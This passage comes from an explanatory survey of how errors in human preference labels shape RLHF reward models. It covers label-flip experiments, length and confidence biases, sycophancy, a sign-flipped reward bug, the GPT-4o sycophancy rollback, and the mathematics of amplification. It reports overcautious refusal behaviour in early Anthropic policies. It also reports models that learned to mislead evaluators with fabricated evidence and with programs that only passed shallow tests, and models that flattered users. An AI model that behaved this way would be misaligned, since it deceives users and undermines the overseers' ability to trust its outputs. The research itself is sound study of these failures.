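Researchers test these effects by reversing some of the labels in an existing dataset and training on the result. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, did this with hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset, swapping the winner and loser in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 161,000 training comparisons. The reward models were small, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Their accuracy on unaltered test comparisons held up much better than the gaps between scores:

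- With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model was still right more than 61% of the time.
- The average gap fell to half its original size at a flip rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.
- With 50% swapped, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test set to almost none, while confident wrong ones did not become more common.

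The formula broadly predicts this pattern, but the larger model does not fit well. It predicts that gaps between nearly equal responses should halve at a flip rate of 25%, and larger gaps at lower rates. Wu estimated the halving points by fitting a curve to five noise levels, with none between 30% and 50%, so the 33% figure is uncertain.

Swapping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. The formula does not predict this, because it assumes unlimited data. The correlation probably rose because a network needs few labels to learn a simple cue such as length, so it can still learn that cue when noise has hidden finer distinctions.

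Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This seems to contradict the formula, under which changing a 55% preference to 45% should do far less damage than changing 95% to 5%. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

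### From flipped labels to a worse policy

A weaker reward matters in practice only if the tuned model gives worse responses. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early test of this at Google. They first trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote pairs of Reddit summaries or chat replies, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted a chosen proportion of the labels. They tuned the language model on these labels with DPO, the method that needs no separate reward model, and measured how often the reward model scored its responses higher than those of the model before tuning.

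Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. The label counts calculated above may explain why the win rate falls faster at higher noise rates. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed for a close call, while raising it from 30% to 40% quadruples that number.

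A 10% increase in label flipping can cause a 30% decrease in performance, but this happened only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Later reports of the finding often omit that condition, including the one by Xu and colleagues. The original paper's abstract omits it too.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, but it did not reduce the damage from noise and sometimes lowered performance further. This fits the account above, in which flipped labels already give the penalty more weight than the developer intended.

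Newer models can also lose a lot at moderate noise rates. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on AI-labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. Tuning raised the length-adjusted win rate from 17.1% to 32.1% with the original labels, but only to 25.1% after the researchers flipped 20% of them. Flipping those labels removed almost half of the gain from tuning.

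The damage from random mislabelling depends on the reward model's design as well as the share of labels flipped. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard reward model and one of their own design on 40,000 comparisons. Their design performed about as well with 40% of labels flipped as the standard model did with 10% to 20% flipped.

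### Noise in graded labels

Some datasets record how strongly a labeller preferred a response, so a label can be wrong about the strength without reversing the preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B with a loss that uses all seven levels, and corrupted the labels in two ways.

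The first was to replace some labels with a random draw from the seven levels. Three of the levels favour the same response as the original label, three favour the other response and one is a tie, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses the preference in only about 11% of all labels. The scores below are accuracies on two public benchmarks for reward models.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
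|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | About 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | About 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | About 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | About 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second was to move labels one level up or down. Even when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label, accuracy was 84.6% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, close to the results with clean labels. Each label moved in a random direction, so the errors tended to cancel out, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. They call this systematic noise and describe the model as robust to it, but a labeller who always exaggerates in the same direction would be a harder test.

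They also say that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost four points. This drop could be chance variation between training runs. Moving 75% of the labels by one level gave 80.8% on RewardBench, while moving all of them gave 84.6%, and the extra noise is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

### Flips that depend on the item

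Xu and colleagues tested errors that follow a pattern. They built a small model that gave each comparison a flip probability based on features such as response length, and reversed the label wherever this probability was high. Unlike random flipping, this method treated all comparisons with the same features the same way, so every label was wrong for some kinds of comparison.

They tuned Pythia-1B with DPO on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the better reply is very easy to recognise. "Accuracy" in the table is how often the tuned model gave the correct reply the higher implied score on unaltered test data. "Win rate" is how often an AI judge preferred the tuned model's replies to those of the starting policy.

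| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy had fallen by about 40 percentage points. A model that learned the pattern of flips perfectly would lose the same amount, because it would be wrong on exactly the kinds of comparison that were mislabelled. Random flips at these rates should reduce accuracy much less, as they did in Wu's experiment, although the two studies used different models and data.

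The win rate fell much faster than accuracy. With only 10% of labels flipped, the tuned model was still 93.5% accurate, but the judge preferred the starting policy's replies about two times out of three. The reverse happened on UltraFeedback, where with 40% flipped, accuracy was 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but the tuned model still won 64% of the time. A policy's ability to tell good replies from bad ones is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of its own replies.

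### How closely artificial flips resemble human mistakes

Random flips model misclicks and inattentive labellers reasonably well, but they model mistakes caused by ignorance or a shared habit less well. The next section covers those mistakes.

Besides random flips, Gao and colleagues tested two other kinds of noise. In one, labels were more likely to be wrong when two responses had similar scores. In the other, the researchers added random errors to the scores themselves. At the same overall rate, all three kinds did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters, not the type. But under all three, the better response in any pair was still more likely than not to be labelled as better. The conclusion therefore does not extend to errors that make most labels wrong for some kinds of pairs and so reverse the preference there.

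Most of these experiments also start from labels that already contain mistakes. If 16% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, about 30% end up wrong, and the signal shrinks to 0.68 × 0.6, or about 0.41, of its error-free strength. The baseline treated as clean still has an error rate of 16%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a reward model to produce the original labels, but a "correct" label in their work is therefore only one that agrees with that model.

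Human errors can also come in groups, as when a labeller misreads a prompt and gets all its comparisons wrong. Flipping the same number of labels independently would spread the errors over many prompts, where correct labels on similar responses could outweigh them.

Labellers may not notice their own slips, either. In another part of Wu's study, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected reply as the one the person had chosen. People did not object 91% of the time. One participant, who had picked a reply about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although that reply described Lucifer as a planet. The page did not show the two replies side by side, which made the swap harder to spot, and the study did not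 measure how often people misclick. Still, the results suggest that asking labellers to justify their choices would catch few misclicks.

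## What do labels reward by mistake?

Unlike random errors, errors shared by many labels can make a reward favour worse answers. Some come from labellers' habits, such as trusting confident answers. Others arise when a developer asks labellers the wrong question or treats a sign that users were pleased as proof that an answer was good.

### Agreement with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged a correct answer. To see whether human labels could be a cause, they examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful,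 more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal.

Together, the features predicted 71.3% of labellers' choices on new pairs, almost as many as Anthropic's largest reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Labellers mildly preferred replies that agreed with the user, but they also preferred truthful ones, and these preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

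The researchers tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. In each case a user stated a false belief, and crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered, and they probably chose the wrong reply because they couldn't tell it was wrong. The test was hard because each agreeing reply had the highest reward-model score of 4,096 attempts.

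The reward model for Claude 2 made similar errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the reply that agreed with the misconception above the full correction 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but that result partly reflects a preference for detail.

Reinforcement learning with this reward model made Claude 2 more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistake less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and imitation must have contributed.

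The analysis of hh-rlhf did not separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which is no mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to grade the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. It covered hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared four responses at a time.

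| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Agreed more, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In hh-rlhf, labellers favoured agreement most when it was warranted. When a user made a valid factual claim, they chose the reply that agreed more 14.5 percentage points more often than the one that agreed less. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference was only 3.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena fits this conclusion less well, because the difference there was 14.2 points for the valid factual claims and 23.4 for the invalid claims about morals or relationships.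 In Community Alignment the same differences were 4.1 and −2.3 points, so labellers slightly favoured replies that challenged the invalid claims.

If most users in a dataset are right, labels that correctly favour agreeing with them may teach a reward model to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a small preference for agreement in the labels can grow during training.

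### Longer answers

Labellers also tend to choose the longer of two answers, and even a slight tendency in the labels can dominate the reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found this with WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Labellers had chosen the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted 61.5% of choices, and the correlation between its scores and the length of answers to the same question was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

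The researchers then tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on the original reward. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and its average reward rose by 0.82. To separate length from quality, they compared answers of similar length before and after tuning. Within these groups the reward rose by only 0.02, so longer answers accounted for about 98% of the gain. That figure is uncertain, because few answers from before tuning were as long as the later ones. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

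Another test replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the untuned one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model tuned on the learned reward. The judges may themselves have favoured longer answers, but they detected little added benefit from the human labels.

A preference for length isn't always a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. But length is much easier for a network to learn than accuracy or relevance. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward model's predictions during training and found that it remained unsure about most comparisons. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. In Wu's experiment, randomly flipping labels hid the subtler distinctions, which made scores depend more on length. Labellers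 therefore introduced only part of this bias, and training the reward model increased it.

### Confident mistakes

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, then asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors. They then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

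| Style | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. A labeller who relied on the crowdworkers' impressions would rank the three styles in reverse order of accuracy. The sample covered five styles, including simple and complex language, so each of the researchers' percentages comes from roughly 60 outputs, but the difference for assertive text is still too large to be chance.

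A separate group rated the same outputs for overall quality, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the high ratings. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. Crowdworkers had also marked the errors in that experiment, and if they missed most of them, the ratings could hardly reflect them, even if people care about facts.

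People's overall impressions of an answer also affected how factual they judged it to be. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different request. Crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be accurate. Even when labellers are asked to judge accuracy separately, their overall impression may therefore influence the rating.

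Anthropic's labellers preferred replies with dead web links, which fits this pattern. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. They note that a dead link is probably among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

Anthropic's reward models made a similar error on a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of not knowing the answer, with a suggestion to search Google. The other was a fluent explanation of the Electoral College that gave the wrong number of electors (270 instead of 538) and the wrong number of votes needed to win (250 instead of 270). The reward models strongly favoured the second reply. Anthropic's researchers wrote both replies for a test, so this example does not show which one labellers would have chosen. It may not even show what the models learned from the labels, because they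 had trained only on text from language models and may have scored human writing inaccurately. However, the largest reward model was confidently wrong on only three comparisons in that test, and all three were between an honest admission of ignorance and a polished but misleading answer.

### Models that become more convincing

Training can produce more of the errors that labellers miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by having people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

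In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on two rewards, one from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

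| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. Evaluators on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the higher approval. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more believable, in one case including invented quotations with economic statistics. The trained model's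 wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often. So the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the effect.

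The size of the effect depends on the setting. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too much to read in three minutes, and the models were small. The programming reward used no human labels, so that result is about shallow checking. But the question-answering results matter for any project that keeps collecting labels as its model improves, as Anthropic did, because they show that labellers' error rate can change during training and measuring it once at the start is not enough. When the reward was based on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. A reward model trained on judgements that are wrong more often than right would learn to prefer incorrect answers.

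### Finding preferences nobody predicted

The studies of agreement, length and confidence each began with a suspicion. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds such patterns without anyone naming them in advance. It has three steps:

1. A standard program converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. This restriction tends to produce features that correspond to recognisable ideas.
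2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects a response's chance of winning.

The regression has the form

P(A over B) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

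where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The value of b shows how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and the last term stops the preference for longer answers from distorting it.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of Reddit posts and a mixture compiled for the Tülu 3 models. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and programming. On average, predicting labels from a few features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some Community Alignment labellers had written reasons for their choices, which the method never used. At least one of a pair's active features matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

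| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
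| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Only some of these associations are mistakes. Labellers in hh-rlhf may have had good reason to reject a vague reply when a helpful one was available, but a reward model could learn from those choices to penalise all uncertainty, including an honest admission that the answer is unknown. The result for sustainability has a similar explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, since three quarters of Community Alignment's labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The labellers were right to reject an irrelevant answer, but a reward model might penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

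Some datasets reward opposite traits. Jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in hh-rlhf. Labellers in hh-rlhf preferred replies that deflected unethical requests, whereas refusal was the feature that Chatbot Arena users disliked most. Developers often combine such datasets and so mix these opposing standards in a single reward.

Voters' preference against refusals on Chatbot Arena had the most serious consequences. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had properly declined a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Since Arena users write their own prompts, many of these votes came from people who had asked for the harmful material and were pleased to get it. It was a mistake to treat their votes as evidence of how a model ought to behave, though they accurately recorded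 what those users wanted.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing, because it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a small part of the data, and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably.

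The same correction changed Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, which developers often cite as evidence of quality. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reversing the labels replaces the voters' standard with the researchers', though few people would defend the original votes as a guide to safety.

The first two steps of the method need no labels, so a developer can also use them to check which differences a dataset can measure. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model told to express diverse values, and varied more in what they recommended. If both responses in every pair share a fault, labellers' choices between them can't train a reward model to avoid it.

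### The wrong question

A gap of this kind caused problems in Anthropic's harmlessness data, even where the labels were correct. Each conversation continued from the reply the red-teamer had picked as more harmful, so conversations got worse as they went on. After the first exchange, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so the reward model could learn from it what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like.

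Bai and colleagues found that many policies from an earlier stage of their project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough for a very high harmlessness score, and learning to recognise a harmful request is easier than learning to be helpful. The researchers had hoped for what they called hostage negotiation, in which the model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, but the data contained almost nothing the model could learn this from.

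They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They later recommended asking labellers for the better reply, but this can also cause errors. In early trials, some labellers who were trying to provoke harmful replies found it confusing to then choose the least harmful one, and often recorded the wrong choice. One purpose of the original design was to let red-teamers explore a weakness as far as it went.

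OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model learned different priorities from those used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Putting helpfulness first in training is a plausible cause, but they did not test this by training a second model with the order reversed.

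OpenAI also asked its labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned to do the same. In hh-rlhf, labellers' choices favoured answers that hedged too little.

Labellers' working conditions could also push many labels in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material or other stress may change which responses people prefer. If labellers under the same conditions shifted together, they might still agree with one another and pass the usual quality checks. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little of it covers people who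 compare responses.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Correct labels can also train a model to do the opposite of what labellers want if there is a mistake in the code that uses them. In 2019, while Ziegler and colleagues were tuning GPT-2 to write with positive sentiment, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The model then learned to produce the text that labellers would rate lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

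A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also affected the KL penalty in a way that kept the model close to natural language, so its output remained fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. Good labels did not help, because the more accurately labellers identified the worst text, the better the policy became at producing it.

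### User reactions as labels

Companies with many users can collect reactions from them at almost no cost. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in April 2025 these reactions contributed to a well-known failure of a reward signal in a public product.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

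OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

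A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer at the time. The user has no second response to compare it with and no instructions about what to value, and nobody checks the facts. A user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their reckless plan brilliant. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

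OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this trial was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because both relied on users' immediate reactions. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when its test results are good.

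It is unclear how much of the failure the thumbs data caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the separate effect of each change. It also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a general effect in tests of 14 models, which agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often when a description of the user came directly before the user's message. Adding memory to an assistant can therefore make it more sycophantic without further training on users' reactions.

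## Why does training enlarge errors in the reward?

Labellers only mildly prefer replies that agree with the user, but a model tuned on their choices can end up agreeing most of the time. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so even a small bias in the scores can have a large effect if the developer optimises strongly. Training also moves the tuned model towards kinds of response that labellers seldom judged, where the reward model is least reliable.

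### When a behaviour becomes more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the exact condition under which tuning makes a behaviour more common. They start from the formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight, exp(r/β), and then rescales. Here r is the response's reward and β is the KL coefficient. Let g be 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. Then

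change in the behaviour's rate = covariance of g and exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the average weight, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's responses. The covariance is positive when responses that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than those that do not. The behaviour need not be the cause of the higher weight. If agreeing replies happen to be longer and the reward model favours length, agreement will increase too.

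For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the behaviour's starting rate, m₁ is the average weight of responses that show it and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting policy shows the behaviour half the time. It is zero if the policy never does, because reweighting can't produce a response that had no chance of appearing.

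When optimisation pressure (1/β) is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

p × (1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / β

Under weak optimisation pressure, only the difference in average reward between the two groups of responses matters. When a user holds a false belief, the groups are responses that agree with the user and responses that correct them. The difference is learned from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one, because comparisons within a group do not show which group should get the higher reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and labels are unlimited, the difference equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response in these mixed pairs.

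### How a 60% preference becomes 96%

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Whenever labellers compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, 60% prefer the agreeing response, so its reward is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.405. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and each unit of optimisation pressure multiplies them by 1.5. The last column shows the same calculation for a policy that initially agrees only 1% of the time.

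| Optimisation pressure (1/β) | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

OpenAI's KL coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to the last row. Real training stops earlier, so its effect would be less extreme but in the same direction.

Shapira and colleagues argue that amplification almost disappears when the starting policy is confident of the facts, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. The last column shows that this holds only when the pressure is weak. A policy that agrees 1% of the time hardly changes at a pressure of 1, but agrees more than a third of the time at a pressure of 10.

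When pressure is stronger, the difference in average reward can also wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose that one agreeing response in ten flatters the user so crudely that 99% of labellers reject it, while the other nine still win 60% of the time. Labellers now choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the crude responses score so badly that the average reward for agreeing responses is 0.09 lower than for corrections. Training reduces agreement at pressures below about 0.1. At higher pressures agreement rises, because training removes the crude responses and makes the smoother ones more common. At a pressure of 10, the policy agrees 96% of the time, as it did without the crude responses.

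### Best-of-N

Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled responses, amplifies behaviours in a similar way without any training. Let U be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. Ignoring ties, best-of-N therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by

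N × U^(N−1)

In the first example, where every agreeing response scores 0.405 higher than every correction, best-of-N picks a correction only if all N samples are corrections. The chance that it picks an agreeing response is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for N = 4 and 96% for N = 9. A gap of 0.01 would give the same percentages, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. In practice, other differences between responses also affect their scores, so a small bias determines the choice less often.

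### Testing reward models for a tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions from existing benchmarks, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the two groups' average rewards.

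Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30% to 40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an answer. The model that wrote these responses was instructed to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a policy would produce without those instructions. The test also does not show that human labels caused the higher scores for agreement, since a reward model can introduce its own biases.

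Next, the researchers applied best-of-N to another model's responses. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This result partly follows from the method, because reward-model scores determined both the grouping of the prompts and the choice of responses. But it does show that a tilt measured on one model's responses can predict how best-of-N affects another's.

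This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model made replies less likely to repeat a user's mistake. A reward model can score agreement above correction on the hardest misconceptions and still do the opposite on the prompts in a particular test.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from every agreeing response to a prompt that contains a false belief:

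penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the first example the penalty is 0.405 at every pressure, and the tuned policy agrees 30% of the time, the same as before. The correction does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the starting policy. It also needs a program that can recognise a false belief and agreement with it, and training could exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers did not test the correction in training.

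### Labelling responses to one's own prompt

Labellers may prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. If so, Anthropic's data should be more biased towards agreement than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's labellers judged responses to their own messages, while OpenAI's mostly judged responses to customers' requests.

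Nobody appears to have tested this. Comparing the two companies' data would not answer the question even if OpenAI's labels were public, because the companies also used different labellers, instructions and tasks. A fairer test would have the writer of each prompt and an independent labeller judge the same responses. Labellers sharing the mistake can't be the only cause, since some labellers in the study by Sharma and colleagues chose persuasive responses that agreed with misconceptions they did not hold themselves.

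Separating the two roles might also cause more misunderstandings, since an independent labeller has to guess what the writer meant.

### From exaggerated scores to worse responses

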